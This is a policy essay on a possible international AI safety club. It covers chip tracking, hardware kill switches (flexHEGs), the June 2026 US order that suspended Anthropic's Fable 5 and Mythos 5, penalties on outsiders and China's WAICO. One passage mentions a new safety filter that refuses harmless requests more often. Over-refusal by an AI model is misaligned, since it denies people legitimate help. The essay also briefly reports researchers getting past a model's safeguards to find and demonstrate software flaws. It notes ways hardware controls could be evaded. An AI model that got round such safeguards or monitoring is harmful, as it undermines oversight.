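The monitoring that prevents chip diversion would also meet much of a safety regime's needs, because a regulator who knows which data centres hold the most chips knows where to look for a large training run. Belfield's plan starts with tracking chips and adds the safety condition last, and G42's proposal would provide much of that tracking. Bean expects real-time tracking under Pax Pass to help enforce export controls on AI chips.

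Pax Silica also includes most of the five supplier governments whose cooperation a chip club would need. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have joined, and Bean counts Taiwan as part of the grouping. The proposed working group on security and resilience would be a natural place for them to discuss safety standards.

Nuclear exporters eventually tightened their terms in 1992. Chip suppliers might be able to do so faster, because customers have to keep coming back for newer chips. If the Emirates import chips every year, the United States can revise its conditions each year.

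Safety is also likely to stay off the list because a buyer will give up only so much for access, and other demands may use up most of that. Suppose a state values access at 10 and puts the burden of diversion checks at 2 and of alignment concessions at 5. It gains 3 by accepting. Adding a safety programme with a burden of 4 would leave it worse off than refusing, so the supplier would have to drop some of its alignment demands. The Carnegie Endowment gives a hypothetical example of a supplier choosing its demands badly, in which the United States trades cutting-edge chips for larger foreign purchases of soybeans.

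Shared monitoring could ease this problem. If half the cost of the safety programme is for equipment and reports that the diversion checks already provide, the programme adds only 2 to the state's costs, and the state still gains 1 by accepting. This is probably the best argument for building on existing arrangements instead of negotiating a new club. It applies only where those arrangements include monitoring of data centres. The Gulf approvals might include it, but the Pax Silica texts do not.

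Weak political support is another obstacle. The EU already regulates the most capable AI models, so its members are natural allies for anyone who wants to add safety obligations. But their fear of losing regulatory autonomy suggests that they see the partnership more as a threat to their rules than as a way to spread them. American officials have also shown little sign of wanting to use it to spread such rules. According to The National, Helberg said at the June summit that his government viewed AI danger in terms of threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity, and that it was careful about releasing America's most advanced models. Members could build common security tests on that concern, but it is far from a demand that they regulate their own developers.

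The United States and China, the two governments at the frontier, are discussing AI safety outside Pax Silica. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary said that American and Chinese officials would work on ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced models, according to VOA. Pax Silica could not easily host those talks, because members choose one another partly for their shared interest in keeping technology from hostile actors. If its members adopted safety obligations, they would have to decide whether a rival that met those obligations could also buy the chips. They could refuse and remain an alliance with safety rules, but allowing the sale would mean giving up the diversion controls that brought many of them together.

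## Promises on both sides: members that defect and suppliers that cut off access

If the members of Pax Silica sold chips to a rival that had passed inspection, they would be relying on it to keep following the rules after the chips arrived. The rival would be relying on them to keep selling, and its ministries and companies would soon depend on the supply. The fourth premise of the case for a club is that both promises are credible.

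### What a departing member keeps

Suppose that a member gains 2 a year from AI access and loses 1 a year by meeting its safety obligations, for a net gain of 1. If access means using a model on the supplier's machines, a member that leaves gets nothing once the supplier closes its account. If access means a single shipment of chips that last five years, a member can leave the day after delivery and still gain the full 2 a year without meeting the obligations.

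The supplier could instead send a fifth of the chips each year. A member that left just before a delivery would hold four batches, with one, two, three and four years of life left. The table shows the member's total gains from that point on.

| Years after the decision | Stays | Leaves with its chips | Leaves a remote service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0 |
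| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

A government that plans three years ahead does better by leaving with the chips. Over four years, leaving and staying are equally good, so only a government that looks further ahead has reason to stay. Faster progress in chip design would help the supplier by making old chips uncompetitive sooner, but the penalty would still take effect slowly. A state that expected to win a decisive lead within two years wouldn't care much about what happened in the fifth year. Model weights give the supplier even less leverage than chips, because the file never wears out.

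The supplier of a continuing service keeps its leverage because cutting off the service harms a member immediately, however long that state has belonged. By contrast, when North Korea left the nuclear treaty, its suppliers had almost nothing left to withhold. A supplier can also suspend a service for a week and then restore it, which lets it punish a small breach without ending the relationship. Its leverage tends to grow, since a member that has built its tax office and hospitals around the service has more to lose each year.

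The threat to cut off access has limits. A member that loses access keeps whatever it has already distilled from the model or learned by using it, and the supplier must detect cheating often enough for the threat to deter it.

### Chips that need permission to run

Suppliers could have similar leverage over chips if the chips needed continuing permission to work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the 2025 paper that warned about agreements based on verification alone, considers a family of designs called flexHEGs.

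1. A second, simpler processor sits beside the AI chip and monitors the work it does and the data it exchanges with other chips.
2. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone breaks into it, the device erases its secret keys and stops working.
3. The second processor holds a set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips may train one model together. It can block work that breaks the rules, or produce a signed statement of what the chip has done, which an inspector can check without seeing the model.
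4. The parties to an agreement can change the rules after the sale by sending an update that carries enough of their digital signatures. The word "flexible" refers to this step.

The rules could require chips to have permits that expire. If a chip needed a new signed permit every three months, a state that left the club would have working chips for three months at most, and a five-year shipment would become something like a subscription.

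Choosing who signs is difficult, though. Suppose seven governments hold keys and any decision needs five of them. If the chips run until five governments order them to stop, a defector is safe as long as three refuse to sign the order. It could also disconnect its data centre from the internet so that the order never arrives. If the chips stop unless five governments renew the permit, disconnecting them achieves nothing, but any three governments can shut down an honest member's data centres by refusing to sign. Only expiring permits would restrain a determined defector, but they are also what an honest buyer has most reason to fear.

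Nobody has shown that the enclosure would withstand tampering by a state that owned thousands of these devices and could practise on them. O'Keefe called on-chip limits one of his more speculative tools, and wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how robust they could be against well-resourced adversaries. A method that opened one device would probably open every device of the same design. The second processor would also have to recognise forbidden work, which developers could try to hide by splitting a large training run into pieces that each looked permitted. The scheme would not restrict ordinary chips that suppliers had already sold.

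Buyers may refuse such chips even if they work. A fault in the permit system could disable a hospital's chips as easily as those used for a forbidden training run, and few armies would accept equipment that foreigners can disable. Some buyers would also suspect hidden functions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Publishing the design would help only if buyers could check that the chips they received matched it. G42's offer to track its American chips continuously shows that a buyer may accept extensive monitoring, but tracking a chip's location threatens its owner less than being able to turn it off.

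### The June 2026 order

Remote access already has an off switch, and in June 2026 the United States used it on its allies.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the research firm Gartner called this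 the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not specify its national security concern. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including several much weaker ones. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that at least one security researcher who saw the work also regarded it as defensive research. Hoefer mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.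 That account came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that early testers including Cisco and Dragos kept their access to a preview version, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026).

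American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The government's letter also covered the approved organisations' foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use a model that was unavailable to the French government.

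The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* gives the terms from a letter by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but refused harmless requests more often.

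Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign partners. ENISA had access and was testing the model by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The wait was three months, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It is unclear whether ENISA had been using Mythos before the order or was still negotiating for access, because The Next Web's article supports both versions.

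The stated grounds for this withdrawal were related to safety. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but argues that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He may well be right, but for a state thinking of joining a club, the motive matters less than the fact that the order had nothing to do with the conduct of the governments it affected. The alleged fault lay in an American company's safeguards, and ENISA could have done nothing to prevent the order or end it sooner.

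The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites a clearer case of a political cut-off, that of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. He has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services.

### How the EU and the Emirates responded

European officials first argued that they deserved better treatment. *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. Brussels then negotiated for access with both the White House and the company.

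By 1 July Regnier was looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos. He said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, and that European legislation was not up for negotiation. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports these remarks and also quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates. Sharaf wanted trusted partners to take part in the process, so that they would all apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

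The two replies suggest different conditions for staying. The Emirates would apparently accept controls on frontier models if they helped design them, which is close to what a safety club would offer. The EU wanted access without any concession on its laws. Neither left, and the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration while its access to the models was still suspended. That is weak evidence of trust, since signing required very little of it. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

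A supplier that wants repeat business normally has reason to treat customers fairly, but the weaker its competition, the less it loses by breaking a promise. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

### Why revocability has a price

An undeserved cut-off has the same effect as a false accusation by an inspector. The loss a member faces if cut off, which includes both the service and the disruption to everything that depends on it, must be large enough to deter cheats but small enough that honest states will risk it. As the yearly chance that the supplier cuts off a state that has kept the rules rises, honest states will accept only a smaller loss, until the largest loss they will risk is too small to deter cheating. A state that depends heavily on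 the service then stays out, while one that could easily manage without it joins and cheats.

The June order probably led many governments to raise their estimates of p. A club could respond by lowering p through agreed grounds for suspension and independent judges, which makes membership safer for honest states and leaves the threat to cheats intact. Or it could lower C through notice periods, second suppliers and local data centres, but these protect cheats as much as honest members. Lowering C is easier for a worried state to do alone, because it doesn't need the supplier's consent.

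### Rules for suspension and expulsion

An agreement could limit the reasons for which a supplier may cut off a member. It would have to treat a member's misconduct separately from a defect in a model. For misconduct, the agreement would list the breaches that count, such as hiding a large training run or refusing an inspection, and the order in which suppliers would restrict access. Suppliers might stop new chip deliveries first, then withdraw the newest models, then the older ones.

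Expulsion should be the club's last resort. An expelled state has nothing more to lose and no reason to admit inspectors, whereas a suspended one can still earn its way back. A state that resigns to avoid punishment poses the same problem. The agreement could require it to return its chips and delete any weights, but nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy, so the club's leverage would depend mainly on what the state still needs from it.

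The natural rule for a defective model is that a supplier that considers it too dangerous for members should also withhold it from its own citizens, at least for ordinary use. Regnier's demand for non-discrimination comes close to this. In June Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, and they were the first to get it back. Founders would probably insist on an exception for their own security agencies and companies that run vital systems. That may be fair if those organisations use the model to repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

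The agreement would also have to say how serious a defect must be. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the method. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first point. A company shouldn't set by itself the standard for its own product, but governments could adopt a similar scoring system and publish the threshold in advance.

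Agreed grounds for cutting off access would limit the supplier's discretion. It could no longer use access as leverage in a trade dispute, and any list of grounds would miss dangers that nobody had foreseen. A general emergency clause would cover those dangers, but the supplier could also invoke it for almost any other reason.

That is the argument for independent adjudication. A supplier could suspend access at once in an emergency, but the suspension would lapse after, say, 14 days unless a panel from several member states confirmed it. Under this rule, the June order would have needed confirmation by 26 June. The supplier would give up considerable control, because the panel might order it to restore a service that it still thought dangerous. It would also have to show the panel its evidence, which might come from spies.

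A panel would also need its own access to the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, although the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. If a close ally with an established testing institute has to wait, the treaty would need to guarantee access for a panel that included less trusted states.

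Even a well-informed panel couldn't restore a member's access to a model. Anthropic is subject to American law, and a foreign ruling would not release it from a Commerce Department order. Reddie points out that it is unsettled whether existing export law covers remote access, since the weights never leave the country. To make the promise credible, Congress would have to write the limits into domestic law, so that a company could challenge an improper order in an American court. Founders could also pay a deposit from which the panel would compensate members for a wrongful suspension. A rich government might treat the deposit as a fee for suspending whomever it liked, but compensation would at least lower C for a wrongly suspended member without lowering it for a cheat, who would get none.

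### Notice, second suppliers and local capacity

A notice period gives an honest member time to move its services elsewhere, but it also lets a cheating member finish what it is doing, because the supplier cannot cut off access until the period ends. With 90 days' notice, a state could complete a 60-day training run on rented compute or send a model millions more questions for distillation.

The agreement could therefore set different notice periods for different uses. Hospitals and tax offices might get 90 days, and large training runs and advanced cyber tools none. A club could also promise to keep an older model available if it suspended a newer one. Anthropic's other models kept running in June, so customers who could manage with those lost much less than ENISA, which wanted Mythos for its cyber abilities. The club would give up little control by keeping an old model available, because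 most states could soon find an open-weight substitute.

A second supplier reduces the damage only if the same government can't stop both. If each of two suppliers has a one-in-ten chance of cutting a state off in a given year and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is one in a hundred, but it may still be one in ten if one government controls both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber helped the EU in June, but OpenAI is also American, and at the US government's request it limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

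A state would need a supplier under another government to be really independent, and at present that often means a Chinese one. Leicht expects Chinese models to be an attractive back-up for some purposes, especially when their weights are open. The club loses control over every member that has such a back-up, because a member could also rely on it after breaking the rules. A club with several supplier governments could avoid some of this loss if they agreed that none would cut off a member alone but all would join a suspension the panel had confirmed. The lead supplier would then give up the power to act alone that its allies objected to in June.

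Local capacity alone gives a member limited protection against a cut-off. The French council concluded that hosting data and compute on French soil might strengthen France's negotiating position, but would not stop the United States from switching off American services there. A data centre in Marseille that runs a model under an American company's control still depends on that company and its government. The data centre would be much safer from a cut-off if it ran an open-weight model on chips that France owned. It would be safer still with its own copy of a frontier model, but the supplier would then have made the irreversible transfer it most wanted to avoid.

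Europe is moving towards cloud and AI capacity that outsiders can't switch off. The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of sovereignty for cloud and AI systems. One aim is to stop any supplier from holding a "kill switch" over sensitive public work, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. Remote access is useful to a safety club because the supplier can cut it off, and the European rules would exclude that power for sensitive public work.

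Few of the services that a state most needs to protect are the ones that most worry its neighbours, which narrows the conflict. A tax office, for example, can usually run on an older model in a local data centre without making anyone outside the country less safe. The club could leave such uses alone and reserve the right to cut off only its newest models, its cyber tools and the largest amounts of compute. This would make joining less risky but also weaken the penalty for cheating, so the club would need better inspectors or a frontier offer valuable enough to deter cheating by itself.

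## Penalties on outsiders: pressure to join or reason to build an alternative

A member that fears being cut off can find a second supplier or build its own capacity. A state that never joined can do the same, and a penalty gives it more reason to. The fifth premise of the case for a club is that penalties push outsiders toward joining more than toward building alternatives, which can be true only if joining would end the penalty.

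### Five kinds of penalty

Members could deny outsiders chips or models, refuse imports made with uncertified AI, put tariffs on their goods, or threaten to sabotage their AI projects.

| Penalty | Who bears the cost | Would joining end it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of chips | The outsider's AI industry, and chip companies that lose sales | Yes under Belfield's agreement; no under present US controls on China |
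| Denial of models | The outsider's users, and developers that lose customers | Only if the supplier's government had agreed to restore access; no foreign government could have ended the order of June 2026 by changing its conduct |
| Import ban on uncertified AI | The outsider's exporters, and buyers in member states | Yes, once the country has its certificate |
| Tariff | The outsider's exporters, and buyers in member states, though a low tariff can leave members better off overall | Yes |
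| Threat of sabotage | The target, and an attacker that risks retaliation | Not by itself |

The same measure can have different entries in the last column. Under Belfield's agreement, China could buy chips if it passed inspection, whereas present American controls would stay in place however strictly China regulated its developers. A penalty that a rival cannot end by joining may still be worth having, since containment can delay a dangerous project, but it gives the rival no reason to accept safety obligations.

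*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole dominance in AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position because AI projects are easy to damage.

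A state whose AI project was threatened with attack could end the threat by stopping the project or by convincing its rivals that the project was harmless. Membership would help only if those rivals trusted the club's inspectors. A club could hardly reserve this threat for outsiders, because its founding states have the most advanced projects and would also be targets. A state that expected an attack might also hide its data centres, which would make inspection harder.

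### Join, endure or build

Suppose a chip ban costs an outsider 3 units a year. Its government could build a domestic chip industry in five years for 10, after which the ban would be harmless. Adding five years of losses from the ban brings the total to 25. Joining the club would end the ban at once, but the safety obligations would cost 2 a year. Joining is therefore cheaper in total for the first 12 years, and building is cheaper after that. If the club raises the penalty to 5 a year, the total for building rises to 35 and joining stays cheaper for 17 years.

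If joining would not end the ban, the government can only endure it or build an alternative. With a penalty of 3 a year, building leaves it better off overall after a little more than eight years, and with a penalty of 5, after seven. A heavier penalty makes joining more attractive to an outsider that can join, but otherwise it makes building more attractive.

These calculations leave out how much a government discounts the future and whether it could build the industry, which a small country usually could not. A large one could also join the club and use its chips while building its own industry.

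### A rival supplier in the ten-state club

Most states would not have to build anything if another country were willing to sell to them. In the ten-state example, joining leaves a state 3 worse off before any incentive, and each other member adds 0.6 to the incentive, so a state joins once five others are in. Let a rival supplier now offer outsiders something worth 2.4, which they would lose by joining. A state that finds k others in the club will join only if

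2 + 0.6k ≥ 5 + 2.4,

so k has to be at least 9. Five members sufficed before, but now each state waits for all the others. A minimum-participation clause would have to require all ten signatures, and even in the full club a member would be indifferent between staying and leaving. If the rival offered slightly more than 2.4, no state would join at all.

The result changes if the value of the rival's offer depends on how many customers it has. Suppose the offer is worth 0.6 for every other state still outside the club, because a supplier with more customers can afford to make better products. A state then joins if 2 + 0.6k ≥ 5 + 0.6(9 − k), which requires at least seven other members. Once the nine other states have joined, the rival's offer is worth nothing to the last one because it has no other customers, so the full club is as secure as it was without a rival. China's offer is more like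 the fixed 2.4, because its home market can support its suppliers whatever other countries do.

The rival's offer raises the threshold only because joining means giving it up. If members could keep using the rival's goods and valued them as much as outsiders did, the offer would not affect the decision to join, and five members would again be enough. A club may have good reason to demand exclusivity if it fears that a member will pass chips to the rival, but it should expect fewer members.

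### Chip controls on China

In 2022, the US restricted both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make its own. Huawei and its Chinese competitors gain customers because Nvidia can't sell its best chips in China, but they struggle to supply those customers without the best manufacturing equipment.

There is decent evidence that the controls slowed China. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The Emirates alone could import more than twice as many Nvidia chips each year under their deal with America. In July 2026 Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a cluster of 8,192 chips. *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral, 2026) reports that it works without American semiconductors. On figures that Huawei published in 2025, each chip performs about 1,000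 trillion operations a second at the low precision common in AI work. That is roughly half the speed of Nvidia's H200, so the cluster's raw speed is about that of 4,000 H200s.

Chinese demand for foreign computing supports the same conclusion. Dodge and Hochberg, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), cite a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Companies have little reason to rent restricted chips or buy smuggled ones if domestic chips are as good and as plentiful.

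The evidence that the controls sped up substitution comes partly from Nvidia. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Nvidia stated in its annual report that by the end of its 2026 financial year the controls had effectively shut it out of China's data-centre computing market, and that this had helped its competitors build larger customer and developer bases. Nvidia has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to sell to China, but the mechanism is plausible because developers who write software for Huawei's chips have to redo some of that work if they go back to Nvidia's.

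The United States has since allowed some sales again, but China has shown little interest. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought the country was "probably many years behind". Bessent gave no figures, and as a member of the administration he has reason to say its policy is working.

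Chinese demand for the H200 may be weak because domestic chips are now good enough for much of the work, or because the Chinese government is steering buyers towards domestic suppliers even though their chips are worse. Buyers may also fear another ban, dislike the licence conditions, or already rent something better abroad. Only the first explanation would mean that substitution had succeeded technically, but in every case a chip that the United States once withheld has become a weaker incentive. A safety club that now offered China the H200 in return for inspections would be offering a chip that China barely buys even when no inspections are required.

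No one can say how much of China's chip industry exists because of the controls of October 2022. China had already set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. Demand for AI chips would have soared even without the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after them. The quality of Chinese models doesn't settle the question either. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and approaches the best closed models on the company's benchmarks, but a strong Chinese model may owe as much to better algorithms, distillation, or Nvidia chips bought before the controls as to Chinese hardware.

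Both effects are probably real but come at different times. China has less computing power today than it would have had without Western controls, but will have a larger chip industry of its own in future. Dodge and Hochberg, who want the tightest possible controls, mention estimates that the Western chokepoints will keep half their strength for five to ten years. That figure deserves little weight, since they note that an AI model largely wrote the part of the article that contains it. But even supporters of the controls do not expect their effect to last indefinitely.

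China's response to containment suggests that a large state that can neither join a regime nor buy the technology will build its own. It doesn't show how an outsider would respond to a penalty it could end by accepting safety rules, because the United States has never offered China those terms.

### The restrictions of November 2026

On the day of the San Francisco signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) released a rule that extended American controls from the sale of chips to their use. The rule took effect on 19 November.

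According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Their subsidiaries count too, wherever they operate. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s running for a year would carry out about 10²⁵ operations, half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for ordinary business use and some training, but not for training a frontier model.

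The rule can also apply to chips already in place. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, needs a US licence if it starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese company (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators whose centres were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for restricted companies, so an operator cannot avoid it by doing the training itself (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

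The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions. The stated reason is a higher risk of diversion. Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to Pax Silica and had just signed the San Francisco Declaration. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had joined a Chinese-led organisation four months earlier, but so had many countries that are not on the list. A government in one of these five countries could probably improve its position by policing its data centres, but it would gain nothing by making its developers test their models.

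The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A country could end this penalty by changing its conduct, so the penalty is closer in form to what a safety club needs, though its purpose is still to contain China.

American courts may narrow the rule. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A penalty that a court might strike down in a year gives an outsider some reason to wait.

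### Retaliation through minerals

China dominates the supply of materials that chips contain or depend on. On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China suspended the ban in November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea. Sky News Arabia's *الصين تدعو لتعزيز التعاون الدولي في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the truce ends in January 2027.

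The timing of the 2024 ban suggests that it was a direct response to the chip controls. Later threats are harder to interpret, because China was also responding to American tariffs. But China has shown that it can hurt countries that deny it access. The harm may also fall on countries that didn't choose the policy, since chipmakers in Japan or South Korea may need the same minerals. As Hagen and Schneider found for tariffs, a club too small to win such a contest may lose members by starting one. Founders would be wise to secure other supplies of minerals before threatening anyone, and Pax Silica is partly an attempt to do that.

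### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid import and export bans and require each member to treat the others alike. A club would have to rely on one of two exceptions.

The first exception covers measures that protect human life, health or natural resources, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily. In 1998 WTO judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing boats drowned sea turtles, because the United States had insisted on its own methods and negotiated seriously with only some exporters. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that allowed other methods if they protected turtles equally well. An import ban on uncertified AI would have a better chance if it were similarly flexible and offered certificates to any country whose rules worked as well as the members' own. Nordhaus's tariff on all of an outsider's goods would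 be much harder to defend, since most of those goods would have nothing to do with AI.

The other exception lets a state protect its essential security interests in circumstances such as war or an international emergency. In 2019 a WTO panel decided that judges could check whether such an emergency existed, and in 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium qualified for the exception. The United States appealed to a court that has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling had no legal effect. China filed a complaint about the chip controls in December 2022, but the controls have continued. Trade law would shape how a club justified its penalties, but it probably could not stop a powerful member from imposing them.

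### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Besides its products, China now has an international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. None of these 29 was a G7 or EU state. By mid-August there were 38 signatories, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). The later ones included Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026).

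The current number is uncertain. The Chinese foreign ministry still gave it as 38 on 9 November, when it announced that China had become the first country to ratify (曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Pakistan's foreign minister told the senate that about 50 countries had joined and that the board would probably first meet in mid-December (SANA's *باكستان تنضم إلى منظمة عالمية في الذكاء الاصطناعي تقودها الصين*). He may have been counting governments that had promised to sign.

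Xi marked WAICO's founding by offering 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres set up with regional groups such as the African Union, and the installation of China's Mazu weather-prediction system in 30 countries. These offers are modest, but they address needs that other organisations have neglected. If all the training places went to the 38 signatories, each would get about 26 a year. A study cited by aicentral compared WAICO with 15 existing AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work.

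WAICO's members would agree to share technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint projects in fields such as medicine, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The founding agreement also aims to keep AI safe, but Xi's offers do not depend on how a member regulates its developers. They do not seem to depend on membership either, since he made them to developing countries in general, and anybody can download China's open-weight models. WAICO is therefore hardly a club in Buchanan's sense. The supply of Chinese technology, rather than WAICO itself, weakens an American-led club, since countries can use that technology without joining.

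That supply has limits. Kessler expected most or all of Huawei's chips to stay in China, so for now outsiders can get Chinese models much more easily than Chinese chips. A state therefore has a good outside option if it wants AI for its schools, but a poor one if it wants to train a frontier model. Reuters reports that the Chinese government is considering restricting foreign access to some of the country's leading models on national security grounds, so a state that turned to China to escape an American cut-off might later lose access to those models too.

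The United States has considered making countries choose between Pax Silica and initiatives that overlap with it. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of June's statement on AI opportunity that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It is unclear whether the department ever sent it. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, another Reuters report, carried by the Straits Times, names Kazakhstan as the only country known to have joined both groups.

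Such a demand would be the exclusivity rule from the ten-state example. Kazakhstan would lose whatever it values in either WAICO or Pax Silica, and Pax Silica's benefits are still mostly planned. Kazakhstan also has minerals that the United States wants, so expelling it would hurt both sides. China, by contrast, doesn't demand such a choice and has even invited the United States to join WAICO, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports. China risks little with the invitation, because the United States is very unlikely to accept, but it makes WAICO look more open than Pax Silica.

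### The objection to closed groups

Some critics object to penalties on outsiders even if the penalties work. At WAICO's founding conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute, the critic of Amodei's coalition, makes two versions of this objection.

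A club of allies would inspect only its own members, and the dangers may lie elsewhere. A biological weapon designed with the help of AI, or a system that escaped human control, would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the club. Inspectors therefore need access to the places where the dangers are, even if those are in countries the allies do not already trust.

Ryan also argues, on grounds of legitimacy, that states which have to comply with rules should have some part in writing them. Developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poorly defended infrastructure leave many of them badly exposed to AI-assisted attacks. Ryan would give the most exposed states a central role in setting testing standards and start a process at the UN General Assembly on how to verify compliance.

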